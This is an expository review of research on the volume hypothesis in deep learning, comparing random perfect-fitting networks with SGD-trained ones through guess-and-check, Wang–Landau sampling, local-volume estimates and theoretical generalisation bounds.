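In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang et al. (2023) argued for their volume hypothesis, that weights that generalise well fill most of the space of weights that fit the training set.

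"Most of the space" means something only after one has chosen a probability distribution $P$ from which to draw the weights. The quantity of interest is then

$$\bar a(P)=\operatorname*{average}_{w\sim P}\big[\,1-E_{\text{test}}(w)\;\big|\;E_{\text{train}}(w)=0\,\big]$$

This is the average test accuracy of the draws from $P$ that classify every training example correctly. The hypothesis predicts that this average is high, and its stronger form predicts that it is about as high as the accuracy gradient descent reaches. If $P$ is uniform over a box, the probability of drawing from a region is the region's share of the box's volume, which is where the hypothesis gets its name. Perfect fits that generalise badly, such as the poisoned networks of Huang and colleagues, are compatible with the hypothesis as long as they are rare.

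In the linear model with two weights, the choice of $P$ can strongly affect how the perfect fits classify a new point. The model classifies the training point $(1,1)$ correctly whenever $w_1+w_2>0$, and puts the new point $(0,1)$ in class $+1$ whenever $w_2>0$. If both weights come from the same bell curve around zero, 75 percent of the perfect fits put the new point in class $+1$. If the first weight's bell curve is ten times as wide, only 53 percent do, because $w_2$ then has little influence on whether the model fits. Widening both curves by the same factor leaves these percentages unchanged.

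Rescaling a layer of a ReLU network doesn't change its predictions, so the overall size of the random weights in each layer doesn't affect random fits. The shape of the distribution they are drawn from could matter, but Peleg and Hein got similar test accuracies with uniform and bell-shaped distributions.

### Guess and check

The most direct test of the hypothesis, called guess and check, repeatedly draws random weights and keeps only the networks that classify the whole training set correctly. These networks are a fair sample of the perfect fits under $P$, found without using gradients.

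Drawing networks at random until one fits can take too many draws to be practical. If a share $p$ of all draws fit, one fit takes $1/p$ draws on average. A function that chose each of $n$ labels by coin toss would fit with probability $1/2^n$, so finding a fit would take about 65,000 draws for 16 examples and 4.3 billion for 32. With ten classes, 30 examples would take $10^{30}$ draws.

Networks that generalise are cheaper to find than this. To fit $n+1$ examples, a draw has to fit the first $n$ and then also get the next one right, so

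$$p_{n+1}=p_n\times a_{n+1}$$

where $a_{n+1}$ is the share of networks fitting the first $n$ examples that classify the next one correctly. If 83 percent of them do, the extra example raises the cost by a factor of 1.2, whereas a coin toss would double it. The cost still grows exponentially unless the accuracy gets close to 100 percent, which is why researchers have used guess and check on tiny training sets with two classes.

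Peleg and Hein found networks that perfectly fit 128 examples of the digits 0 and 7, which are easy to tell apart, by drawing networks at random. Guessing all 128 labels correctly by coin toss would have taken about $3\times10^{38}$ draws. Random networks are therefore very different from random functions, and several proofs about random perfect fits build on this difference.

### Sixteen handwritten digits

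The talk *Loss landscape is all you need* describes the main experiment in the 2023 paper by Chiang, Ni and colleagues. They gave LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights, between 2 and 32 training images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. For guess and check, they drew every weight uniformly between $-1$ and $1$. The random fits did about as well on test images as networks trained with SGD, and much better than linear models, even though a network of this size can fit its training images and still misclassify 10,000 test images.

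Chiang and colleagues compared only networks with similar training losses, after dividing out the size of each layer's weights. They acknowledge that SGD would do much better without this grouping, because most of the random fits have higher losses. If SGD tends to find perfect fits with large margins, the comparison leaves out any benefit of that tendency, because it includes only the few random fits that also have large margins.

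To handle more training examples and classes, Chiang and colleagues replaced guess and check with searches that don't use gradients. One search changed a single weight at a time, and another tried random changes to the best network so far. Test accuracy was again similar to SGD's. But these searches don't sample evenly from all perfect fits, and the researchers say the results don't directly support the volume hypothesis.

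Peleg and Hein repeated the two-class experiment and found a problem with the starting weights. When SGD starts from weights drawn between $-1$ and $1$, the scores are so large that the loss and its gradient nearly vanish as soon as every training image is right. Training then practically stops, with the boundary still close to some of the images. The usual Kaiming initialisation gives smaller scores, so SGD keeps improving the margins after it has fitted the data. They collected 2,000 LeNets with each method, all of which fitted the same 16 images of 0s and 7s:

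| Method | Random weights | Average test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and check | Uniform from $-1$ to $1$ | 82.8 |
| SGD | Uniform from $-1$ to $1$ | 83.6 |
| SGD | Kaiming | 96.3 |

The random fits were about equally accurate under all the initialisations, so they match SGD in the first two rows only because a poor initialisation made SGD less accurate. With a normal initialisation, random fits make more than four times as many errors as networks trained with SGD.

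Peleg and Hein also trained 500 random fits further with SGD. This raised average test accuracy from 82.5 to 95 percent and improved almost every network. In another test, they stopped well-initialised SGD after one epoch, when its losses were in the same range as those of the random fits once the scale of the weights was divided out. SGD's networks still did better on new images, even when compared at equal loss, the condition under which Chiang and colleagues had found a tie.

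Peleg and Hein conclude that the networks SGD finds take up only a small part of the volume of perfect fits. This counts against the stronger form of the hypothesis, at least on such small training sets. But the random fits score 83 percent on a task where guessing would score 50, so the architecture alone accounts for much of the accuracy.

### Wider and deeper networks

Peleg and Hein found that the test accuracy of random fits stayed about the same as networks got wider, even though larger networks can fit the same data in more ways. The exception was a slight rise for narrow LeNets on CIFAR-10. SGD's test accuracy, by contrast, rose with width. They tested LeNets, which had 269 to 43,746 weights on MNIST, as well as fully connected networks and small ResNets, using training sets of up to 32 images from MNIST and up to 24 from CIFAR-10. The share of randomly drawn networks that fitted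 the training set also hardly changed with width. This share is linked to the accuracy of random fits because it is the product, over successive training examples, of the accuracy on each example of the random networks that fit all the earlier ones.

Chiang and colleagues had reported that random fits do improve with width. The disagreement comes from how the two groups divide out the scale of the weights before grouping networks by loss. Chiang and colleagues divided each score by the product of the lengths of the layers' weights, which isn't comparable between narrow and wide layers. Peleg and Hein used

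$$\tilde\rho(x)=\frac{g(w,x)}{\max_z\lVert\nabla_x g(w,z)\rVert}$$

where the maximum runs over all training and test images $z$. The denominator estimates how fast the score difference can change as the input moves. If an image has a score difference of 2 and no unit step can change it by more than 4, the boundary is at least half a unit away. At a fixed loss, random fits get better with width under the first normalisation and worse under the second. The plain average over all random fits needs no normalisation, and it shows no clear trend.

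By contrast, random fits generalised worse with every added layer, and SGD's networks either got worse or stayed the same. Deeper networks were also less likely to fit the training set by chance. Because the decline appeared with both methods, Peleg and Hein attribute it to the architecture. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general, since deep networks are known to do well with enough data.

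When the narrowest LeNet trained on 400 images, it still fitted all of them and did much better on new images. So better weights also exist for this network, but SGD didn't find them from the small training set.

### Wang–Landau sampling

Testing the hypothesis on hundreds of examples requires a method that can measure the volume of perfect fits without relying on random draws to find them. In 2001, Wang and Landau published a method for a similar problem in physics, counting the states of a material at each energy when some energies are astronomically rarer than others.

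Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, applied it to networks whose weights are all $+1$ or $-1$, so the possible networks are finite in number. The algorithm sorts them into cells by training accuracy $A$ and test accuracy $Q$, and estimates $g(A,Q)$, the number of networks in each cell. At the start, every estimate is 1, a count of visits $H$ is zero for every cell, and a factor $f$ is set to about 2.718. The algorithm then takes a random walk:

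1. Flip the signs of a few randomly chosen weights in the current network.
2. Measure the new network's accuracies, $A'$ and $Q'$.
3. Move to the new network with probability $\min\big(1,\,g(A,Q)/g(A',Q')\big)$, and otherwise stay at the old one.
4. Multiply the estimate $g$ for the current cell by $f$, and add one to its count of visits.

When the walk has visited all cells about equally often (the least-visited cell has, say, 80 percent of the average count), the algorithm resets the counts to zero and replaces $f$ with its square root. This makes the corrections to $g$ smaller each time, and the run ends when $f$ is very close to 1.

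Suppose that 990 perfect fits have a test accuracy of 70 percent and 10 have 90 percent. A walk that accepted every change would spend 99 percent of its time among the 990. But if the estimates $g$ of the two groups' sizes are in the ratio 99 to 1, the walk accepts only one in 99 moves from the small group to the large one, and every move in the other direction. It then visits both groups equally often, which is a sign that the estimates are right, up to a common factor. The estimates show that a randomly chosen perfect fit would almost certainly have 70 percent accuracy.

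This works because the walk approaches perfect fits through networks with one or two errors, instead of starting from scratch after each failure. To cover a wide range of accuracies, Pakman and colleagues divided the range into overlapping parts, ran a separate walk in each, and swapped networks between neighbouring walks.

### Where random networks do better

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, had earlier used Wang–Landau methods on networks with ordinary weights, confined to a box. They treat the weights as the positions of atoms and the training loss as energy. The entropy $S(L,a)$ is the logarithm of the volume of weights with training loss $L$ and test accuracy $a$. A random network with training loss $L$ then has the average test accuracy

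$$\langle a\rangle_L=\frac{\int_0^1 a\,e^{S(L,a)}\,da}{\int_0^1 e^{S(L,a)}\,da}$$

For larger networks, they replaced the random changes of single weights with a simulation of molecular motion, which moves all the weights at once.

At low training losses, networks picked at random did better than those trained with SGD on several tasks. In separating two spirals of points, with 40 training points and networks of 116 weights or more, random networks were ahead by a wide margin in all eight versions of the task. On 250 MNIST digits, a convolutional network with 362 weights was generally more accurate when picked at random than when trained with SGD to the same loss, especially when that loss was small. Random versions of a ten-layer ResNet with 43,604 weights also had a strong advantage on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images. On house prices, random networks had clearly lower test losses than trained ones.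 On a polymer property predicted from a language model's features, their losses were slightly lower or about the same. The journal version, *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026), again reports that random networks with low losses generally outperform those trained with SGD.

The advantage shrank as networks got wider. Yang and colleagues tested networks with two hidden layers of 30 to 1,000 units on a regression task with 250 training points. They used Adam for this task because SGD did much worse, and by 1,000 units the advantage over Adam had disappeared. Equal performance still supports the volume hypothesis, which requires only that random networks generalise about as well as trained ones.

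*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (2025) uses the same approach and reports an even larger advantage in networks that grok. Its explanation is that ordinary optimisers lower the training loss too quickly and get trapped among solutions that don't generalise, much as a liquid turns to glass when it cools too fast. An experimental optimiser based on Wang–Landau sampling removed the delay before generalisation and found solutions that generalised despite having large weights, so small weights are not necessary for good generalisation on that task.

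### Where gradient descent stays ahead

Pakman and colleagues wanted to reconcile these results with those of Peleg and Hein. They suspected that the size of the training set explained the difference, so they used training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images, with equal numbers from each of the ten classes. The images came from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures. The "base" network had 75,958 weights. A deeper one had an extra convolutional layer, and a wider one had twice as many units in its hidden fully connected layer. For comparison, they trained the same networks by gradient descent with Adam, using a method suited to binary weights.

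With 30 MNIST training images, random fits of the base network had a test accuracy of 28.5 percent, compared with 58.7 percent for full-batch gradient descent. With 300 images the accuracies were 66.6 and 83.2 percent, and with 600 they were 75.0 and 88.5 percent. The table shows full-batch gradient descent's lead, in percentage points, for all the networks.

| Dataset and network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
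|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 |

In all six cases the lead is much smaller with 600 images than with 30, but it never disappears. For the deeper network on MNIST, it grows again between 300 and 600 images. The lead over SGD with small batches grows between 300 and 600 images in three of the six cases, but by about one point or less. Some of these increases may be noise, since the deeper network's gradient descent result at 300 MNIST images has an uncertainty of 5.8 points.

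A lead measured in percentage points also tends to shrink because both methods get closer to 100 percent. With 30 MNIST images, random fits of the base network make 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent, and with 600 images they make 2.2 times as many. This ratio of error rates rises for all three networks on MNIST and falls for all three on Fashion-MNIST. Whether random fits are catching up therefore depends partly on the dataset and the measure.

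With more training images, the test accuracies of random fits also cluster more tightly around a single value. With 30 images, perfect fits often differ considerably in test accuracy, while with 600 nearly all of them are close to the typical value. Pakman and colleagues connect this with evidence that regions of low training loss shrink as datasets grow.

Guess and check could not have produced these results. If at most 75 percent of random fits classify each new image correctly, going from 300 to 600 images multiplies the number of draws needed by at least $10^{37}$. Wang–Landau sampling is feasible, but the runs with 300 or 600 images each took between 274 and 645 hours on graphics processors, even though the networks were tiny by current standards. Pakman and colleagues stress that binary weights differ from the continuous weights of ordinary networks.

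### Why the studies disagree

Pakman and colleagues think training set size probably explains the disagreement, because gradient descent matters most when data are scarce and the architecture matters more as data accumulate. Their own measurements partly fit this explanation, but it can't account for the whole disagreement. Yang and colleagues found random networks ahead with 40 training examples and with 250 MNIST digits, whereas Pakman and colleagues found them 8 to 17 points behind full-batch gradient descent with 300 MNIST digits.

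Width may explain more of the difference between the results. The MNIST network of Yang and colleagues had 362 weights, about 1/200 as many as the base network of Pakman and colleagues. Peleg and Hein found that SGD does worse in narrow networks, while narrowness hardly affects random fits. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the advantage of random networks shrank as width increased. Both findings suggest that random networks compare well with SGD in very narrow architectures because SGD does badly there. But in Pakman and colleagues' experiments, doubling the width of a layer made little difference to gradient descent's lead, and random fits became slightly more accurate in most cases.

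The studies also differ in which random networks they accept. Peleg and Hein accept every network with zero training error, as do Pakman and colleagues. Yang and colleagues compare networks with the same training loss, and a very low loss requires large score margins as well as correct predictions. In their experiments, random networks became more accurate as the loss fell, until their accuracy levelled off. Part of these networks' advantage could therefore come from meeting a stricter requirement than a perfect fit.

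This difference can't be the whole explanation. An earlier application of the Wang–Landau method, *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022), required exactly 100 percent training accuracy and still found that random fits had much higher test accuracy than typically trained networks. Those networks were very small, with layers only a few units wide, which again suggests that width matters. Their random fits generalised better with more depth, whereas those in Peleg and Hein's experiments generalised worse.

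Neither guess and check nor Wang–Landau sampling can yet settle the question for the large networks used in practice. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) say it is an open question whether the hypothesis holds for wide and deep networks.

### The volume around one trained network

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate a different kind of volume, and can do so for much larger networks. They start from one trained network and examine how far its weights can change before its behaviour changes too much. They measure the change in behaviour by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two networks give the same probabilities to all classes and grows as their probabilities differ. The network's neighbourhood contains all the weight settings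 that can be reached in a straight line from the trained weights while the average divergence stays below a cutoff, usually 0.01. Its local volume is the probability that a random initialisation lands in this neighbourhood.

To estimate the size of the neighbourhood, they pick random directions $u$ and find the distance $r(u)$ to its edge in each one. For a network with $N$ weights, the ordinary volume is proportional to the average of $r(u)^N$. (The estimate of the probability also has to take into account how likely the initialisation is to produce each point.)

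The large exponent makes the volume hard to estimate. Even with only 1,000 weights, a direction in which the edge is 10 percent farther away contributes $1.1^{1000}$, or about $10^{41}$, times as much volume. A few rare directions can therefore contribute nearly all of the volume, and a random sample is likely to miss them. Scherlis and Belrose use information that Adam collects during training to sample flat directions more often, then correct for the oversampling when they average. Their estimates are much larger than those from random directions, but are still best read as lower bounds. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated probability is one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$.

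Scherlis and Belrose also compared two networks with 3.4 million weights trained on CIFAR-10. They trained one normally and the other with a poison term like that of Huang and colleagues, which made it fit its training images but fail on others. At the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller local volume, which agrees with what Huang and colleagues had found in small networks. But for much of training, until about 30,000 steps, its volume was the larger. They explain that the poison term at first kept the network from learning much, and networks that have learned little have large local volumes. So a larger local volume is a sign of better generalisation only between networks that fit their training data about equally well.

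This volume covers the surroundings of a single network, whereas the hypothesis is about the combined volume of all perfect fits of a given quality. Suppose that every region of good fits is a thousand times as large as every region of bad ones, but there are a million times as many bad regions. Each good network then has a larger local volume than any bad one, but 99.9 percent of random perfect fits are bad. Testing the hypothesis would therefore also require the number of regions, which nobody knows for a large network. The neighbourhoods that Scherlis and Belrose use also leave out perfect fits that behave differently from the trained network on the comparison images, even if those fits generalise just as well.

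They do give a formula that connects the combined volumes with what training finds. Let $A$ and $B$ be two regions of weights with low training loss, for example one with good test accuracy and one with bad. Then

$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{training ends in }A)}{\Pr(\text{training ends in }B)}=\log\frac{\mu_0(A)}{\mu_0(B)}+\log\frac{d(A)}{d(B)}$$

where $\mu_0$ is the probability that the random starting weights already lie in the region. The factor $d$ is how much more likely training is to end in the region than a random draw is to land there. Under the strongest version of the volume hypothesis, training picks fairly among weights with the same loss, so the last term is zero. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks, and suggest that the volume term may merely be larger than the last one. In Peleg and Hein's experiment with 16 digits, if the accurate networks that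 SGD finds really occupy only a small part of the volume, even this weaker version fails.

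## What does theory say about a typical perfect fit?

A perfect fit chosen at random provably does well on new data if random weights produce the true function often enough for the size of the training set. The proof is a short counting argument, but nobody knows whether the condition holds for real photographs. Other theorems show that in some cases with few training examples, nearly all perfect fits do worse than the one gradient descent finds, or no better than chance.

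### Why simple functions come up more often

Many settings of a network's weights give the same function, meaning the same predictions on every input. Some functions have far more settings than others, so weights drawn at random are more likely to give those functions.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured this in a small ReLU network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and a yes-or-no output. There are $2^7=128$ possible inputs, so a function is a list of 128 answers, and there are $2^{128}$, or about $3\times10^{38}$, such lists. The network can produce almost all of them. If they were all equally likely, 10 billion random draws would almost certainly never give the same function twice. In the experiment, which used up to 10 billion draws, the $r$-th most common function had a probability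 close to

$$P(r)=\frac{1}{r\,\ln 2^{128}}\approx\frac{1}{89\,r}$$

The most common function therefore came up about once in 89 draws. If the formula also holds for functions too rare to sample, the most common function is about $10^{39}$ times as likely as the least common.

To measure how complex a function is, Valle Pérez and colleagues used Lempel–Ziv compression, which shortens a list by exploiting its repeated patterns. All the common functions had lists that compress well. This agrees with a bound from algorithmic information theory,

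$$P(f)\le 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

where $K(f)$ is the complexity of the function $f$, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the network but not on $f$. The theory doesn't prove that random networks favour some functions over others. It shows only that if they do, the favoured functions must be simple. In a convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the more probable labellings were also simpler, by a different measure of complexity.

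*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) explains the preference by comparing weights to computer programs. Suppose every program is a string of 100 bits, and the computer ignores everything after the first "END". If a program ends after 10 bits, the other 90 can be anything, so a random string has a $2^{-10}$ chance of being that program. For a program that needs 60 bits, the chance is $2^{-60}$. Short programs would lose this advantage if each valid program were counted once, instead of once for every string that encodes it. In a neural network, if a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights are like the ignored bits, because they can take any value without changing the function.

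### Which networks favour simple functions

A preference for simple functions has to be strong to be useful, because there are far more complex functions than simple ones. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly like $2^K$. If each has a probability of about $2^{-K}$, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any complexity. If the probability falls more slowly as $K$ grows, most random networks compute complex functions.

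Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, weakened the preference for simple functions by making the random weights eight times as large. They used ten-layer networks for functions of seven binary inputs, with tanh units, whose output follows an S-shaped curve, in place of ReLUs. The same increase in weights hardly changes the preference in ReLU networks. Even with the larger weights, the simplest functions were about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function, but there were so many more complex functions that most random draws were complex.

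They then trained networks from both kinds of starting weights to fit 64 of the 128 inputs perfectly, and tested them on the other 64. When the true function was simple, the networks with large starting weights made considerably more errors. When it was very complex, both kinds did badly. A learner that chose uniformly at random from all $2^{64}$ functions that fit the training inputs did no better than chance.

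Larger starting weights also change the course of training, which might have caused the extra errors. But Mingard and colleagues could predict the main trends without modelling training. They multiplied the probability that a random network has a given complexity by the probability that functions of that complexity fit the training data. The result was close to what SGD produced.

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, compared more architectures. They drew random weights, evaluated each network on a grid of inputs, and split the resulting pattern into waves of different frequencies. Their main measure of complexity is the average frequency,

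$$C(f)=\frac{\sum_k k\,\tilde f(k)}{\sum_k \tilde f(k)}$$

where $\tilde f(k)$ is the strength of the wave with frequency $k$. A function that changes slowly across the grid has a low value. Compressibility and a measure based on polynomials gave similar rankings.

Random ReLU networks computed simple functions at every depth and weight size tested. With tanh, sine or Gaussian units, complexity rose sharply as the networks got deeper or their weights larger. Skip connections kept complexity low. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals in each layer, removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying signals by one another, as attention layers do, made the functions more complex, while changing the networks' width made no difference.

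The complexity of a network with random weights also correlated strongly with that of the same architecture after training. Teney and colleagues built a network with no preference among frequencies, and it was practically useless even though gradient descent could train it. But architectures that favour more complex functions can do better on tasks with complicated answers, such as modular arithmetic.

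### From common functions to low test error

Buzaglo and colleagues use this preference to prove a guarantee. They assume that some true function determines every label, and that a random network matches it on all inputs with probability $p$. Guess and check draws networks without using the training data, so the whole sequence of draws could be written down in advance. A network that matches the true function appears after about $1/p$ draws on average. This network fits any training set, so guess and check stops there at the latest. It therefore returns one of roughly $1/p$ networks chosen independently of the data.

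A network with a test error of at least $\varepsilon$ gets $n$ independent training examples right with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n\le e^{-\varepsilon n}$. The chance that at least one such network on the list fits by luck is at most the length of the list times this probability, or $e^{-\varepsilon n}/p$. Setting this equal to a small number $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

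$$\varepsilon=\frac{\ln(1/p)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

The number of draws before the first match is itself random, so the full proof needs slightly larger constants. For $p<1/2$ and $\delta<1/5$, a random perfect fit has a test error below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ whenever

$$n>\frac{\ln(1/p)+3\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

For example, suppose $p=2^{-1000}$ and there are 10,000 training examples. Then $\ln(1/p)$ is about 693, and for 95 percent confidence ($\delta=0.05$) the other term is about 11. The test error is therefore guaranteed to be at most $704/10{,}000$, or about 7 percent. The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula, so a larger network weakens the guarantee only if it makes the true function rarer.

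If $p$ is near $2^{-n}$, the guarantee is useless, because $\ln(1/p)/n$ is about $\ln 2$ and the bound is at least 69 percent, which is worse than the 50 percent error of tossing a coin. Labels chosen by coin toss would match the training labels just as often, so lucky fits could be as common as correct ones. With 10,000 examples, the bound falls below 50 percent only if $p$ is above about $2^{-7200}$.

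The same method bounds the share of bad fits for a single training set. If $n$ exceeds $\big(\ln(1/p)+6\ln(2/\delta)\big)/\varepsilon$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, fits with test error of at least $\varepsilon$ make up less than a fraction $\delta$ of all perfect fits. In the example with $p=2^{-1000}$, fits with at least 10 percent test error almost certainly make up only about one part in $10^{22}$ of all perfect fits.

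### Large networks and small teachers

The guarantee depends on $p$, which nobody can measure directly for a large network. Buzaglo and colleagues find a lower limit for $p$ by assuming that a small teacher network computes the true function exactly. The large network is the student, and every weight takes one of $Q$ values, including zero, with equal probability.

Consider a two-layer student without bias terms. It matches the teacher if some of its hidden units copy the teacher's units and all its other hidden units have an outgoing weight of zero. The incoming weights of those other units can be anything. With $d$ inputs, $a$ hidden units in the teacher and $b$ in the student, this fixes $da+b$ weights, so

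$$p\ge Q^{-(da+b)}$$

With 20 inputs, 5 teacher units, 1,000 student units and four possible values per weight, only 1,100 of the student's 21,000 weights have to be right. So $\ln(1/p)$ is at most 1,525, and 20,000 examples guarantee a test error below 7.7 percent with 95 percent confidence. A standard bound that counts all $4^{21{,}000}$ possible weight settings would give about 146 percent.

In deeper networks, switching off an unneeded unit requires setting its weights to every teacher unit in the next layer to zero, so the number of fixed weights grows with the teacher's width times the student's. Buzaglo and colleagues reduce this number by giving each unit its own scale factor, which switches the unit off when set to zero. The number of additional fixed weights needed for a wider student then grows only in proportion to its width. They prove similar results for convolutional networks.

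It's unclear whether real tasks have teachers this small. For a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, Buzaglo and colleagues estimate that guaranteeing 30 percent test error would require a teacher with an eighth as many channels per layer and about 241,000 weights. Nobody has found such a teacher, and they note that no network had reached zero test error even on MNIST. With continuous weights, a random network practically never matches the teacher exactly, so their proof for that case assumes a margin around the teacher's decisions. For Gaussian data, the margins they measured were so small that the resulting bound was no better.

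### Width and depth in matrix factorisation

Alexander and colleagues prove that random fits can fail where gradient descent succeeds. They study matrix factorisation, but allow training on any linear measurements of the unknown matrix, not just its known entries. They test how well the product of the factors predicts measurements perpendicular to all those used in training, such as missing entries.

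As the layers get wider, random fits lose their advantage over weights drawn without looking at the data. In the earlier matrix with rows $(1,2)$ and $(2,?)$, rank 1 requires the missing entry to be 4. But every entry of a wide random product is a sum of many small random terms, so the entries approach independent draws from a bell curve as the width grows, and fitting the three known entries helps less and less in predicting the fourth. With Gaussian weights and layers of width $k$, the advantage over chance shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt k$.

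Gradient descent doesn't have this problem. Alexander and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that, for two-layer linear factorisations, gradient descent from very small random weights comes close to the true matrix if the measurements are suitable. The probability that it succeeds approaches 1 as the layers get wider. They describe their combined result as the first proof that guess and check can be worse than gradient descent.

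Depth has the opposite effect. When many random matrices are multiplied, the largest singular value of the product outgrows the others, so the product approaches rank 1. Alexander and colleagues prove that, if the true matrix also has rank 1, the chance that a random fit generalises badly falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. The proof assumes linear layers, suitable measurements and weights scaled to keep the size of the product fixed. It doesn't cover true matrices of higher rank, for which a strong preference for rank 1 could be harmful.

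The experiments used 5-by-5 matrices of rank 1 and 15 measurements. Random fits got worse with width and better with depth, including for some nonlinear factorisations that the theorems don't cover. Gradient descent did well throughout, though less so with one kind of nonlinear unit. The width theorem counts any solution with training loss below a fixed threshold as a fit, so it doesn't rule out good random fits under a threshold that gets stricter as the network gets wider.

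### Linear classifiers with few examples

For linear classifiers, Chen and El Alaoui (2026), in *How abundant are good interpolators?*, work out how good a typical perfect fit is. One of their two models of the data has a Gaussian cloud of points for each class, in $d$ dimensions. The centres of the clouds lie on opposite sides of the origin, each at a distance $\sqrt\lambda$, and both clouds have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The test error depends only on the overlap $x$, the cosine of the angle between the classifier's weight vector and the line through the two centres:

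$$E_{\text{test}}=\Phi\big(-\sqrt\lambda\,x\big)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below $z$.

Chen and El Alaoui prove that, if there are few enough training examples per dimension, all but an exponentially small share of perfect fits have nearly the same overlap, and they give equations for it. With $\lambda=1$, the best possible classifier has a test error of 16 percent. At the same $\lambda$ and one training example per ten dimensions, the equations give an overlap of about 0.07, so a typical perfect fit has a test error of about 47 percent, hardly better than guessing.

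Much better fits are easy to find. One can multiply each training input by its label, $+1$ or $-1$, and use the average as the weight vector. With 300 examples in 3,000 dimensions, this weight vector usually classifies every training example correctly. Its overlap is about 0.30, and its test error is about 38 percent.

Chen and El Alaoui compared typical fits with two practical methods in 3,000 dimensions, using between 0.01 and 1 examples per dimension. One method was gradient descent on the logistic loss, and the other chose the perfect fit best aligned with the average just described. Both methods found fits that were clearly better than a typical one at every ratio. Perfect fits as good as the one gradient descent finds are therefore extremely rare in this setting.

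A likely reason is the part of the weight vector that is perpendicular to all the training inputs. With 300 examples in 3,000 dimensions, this part covers 2,700 dimensions, and in a random fit it is pure noise. Removing it would lower the test error from 47 to about 41 percent without changing any prediction on the training set. Gradient descent that starts from zero never adds this part. The gap between the methods and a typical fit closes as the number of examples per dimension grows, because the data then constrain the weights more.

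An earlier paper appears to reach the opposite conclusion. In *Good Classifiers are Abundant in the Interpolating Regime*, Theisen, Klusowski and Mahoney (2020) sampled 10,000 linear classifiers that perfectly fitted 350 MNIST images of zeros and ones. Nearly all had at least 95 percent test accuracy. On clothing pictures, about 60 percent of the perfect fits reached 95 percent test accuracy and nearly all reached 92 percent. Theisen and colleagues also built perfect fits with test accuracies close to zero by adding misleading training examples, so bad fits exist but are very rare.

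Theisen and colleagues conjectured that test errors cluster around a typical value, and Chen and El Alaoui proved it for their models. But Theisen and colleagues judge a fit against the worst possible one, while Chen and El Alaoui judge it against what gradient descent achieves. The data also differ. Zeros and ones are easy to tell apart, and Chen and El Alaoui point out that the earlier paper's theoretical analysis implicitly requires the centres of the clouds to move apart as the number of dimensions grows.

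If the centres are five times as far out ($\lambda=25$), still with one example per ten dimensions, the typical test error in the equations falls from 47 to about 20 percent. The average of the labelled inputs would then have a test error of only about 0.001 percent. So a typical fit can be much better than chance and still be far worse than one that a simple method finds.

### When the test error is exactly zero

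Yoshida and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for regression, where the training targets are exact numbers instead of classes. Let $D$ be the number of weights, and let $E$ be the dimension of the set of weights that compute the true function. With probability 1, a random perfect fit has zero test error once

$$n\ge D-E+1$$

Each exact target gives an equation the weights must satisfy, which removes at least one dimension from the set of wrong fits. After $n$ examples, that set has at most $D-n$ dimensions. When this is less than $E$, the wrong fits take up no volume compared with the correct ones, just as a line has no area in a plane. For example, the model $g=uvx$ has two weights and computes $g=x$ whenever $uv=1$, which is a curve of dimension 1. The theorem therefore requires two examples, though one is enough here.

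For the two-layer network with 20 inputs, 5 teacher units and 1,000 student units, now with bias terms, the threshold is 1,107 examples, while the student has 22,001 weights. Buzaglo and colleagues would fix 1,106 weights in the same network, one fewer than the threshold.

The theorem assumes that there is no noise, that the student can represent the true function exactly, and that the student's units are analytic, which allows tanh units but rules out ReLUs. Yoshida and colleagues also apply the theorem to deep linear networks, where the threshold number of examples is one more than the number of parameters in the teacher, however large the student is. But with $m$ inputs, $m+1$ examples normally determine a linear function, and the teacher has at least $m+1$ parameters. So once there are enough examples for the theorem to apply, every perfect fit already computes the true function, whatever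 method found it.

The theorem doesn't apply to classifiers that merely get every label right. In the linear model with two weights, every pair of weights with a positive sum correctly classifies the training point $(1,1)$ with label $+1$. These pairs fill half a plane, so fitting the example doesn't reduce the dimension of the set of possible weights.

### Which results conflict?

The theorems reach different conclusions mainly because they make different assumptions:

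| Result | Setting | Main condition | Typical perfect fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buzaglo and colleagues | Classification | True function common enough for the number of examples | Low test error |
| Alexander and colleagues, width | Matrix factorisation | Width grows, measurements stay fixed | No better than chance |
| Alexander and colleagues, depth | Linear matrix factorisation | True matrix has rank 1 | Nearly perfect |
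| Chen and El Alaoui | Linear classification | Few examples per dimension | Worse than gradient descent |
| Yoshida and colleagues | Regression with exact targets | Number of examples above a threshold | Zero test error |

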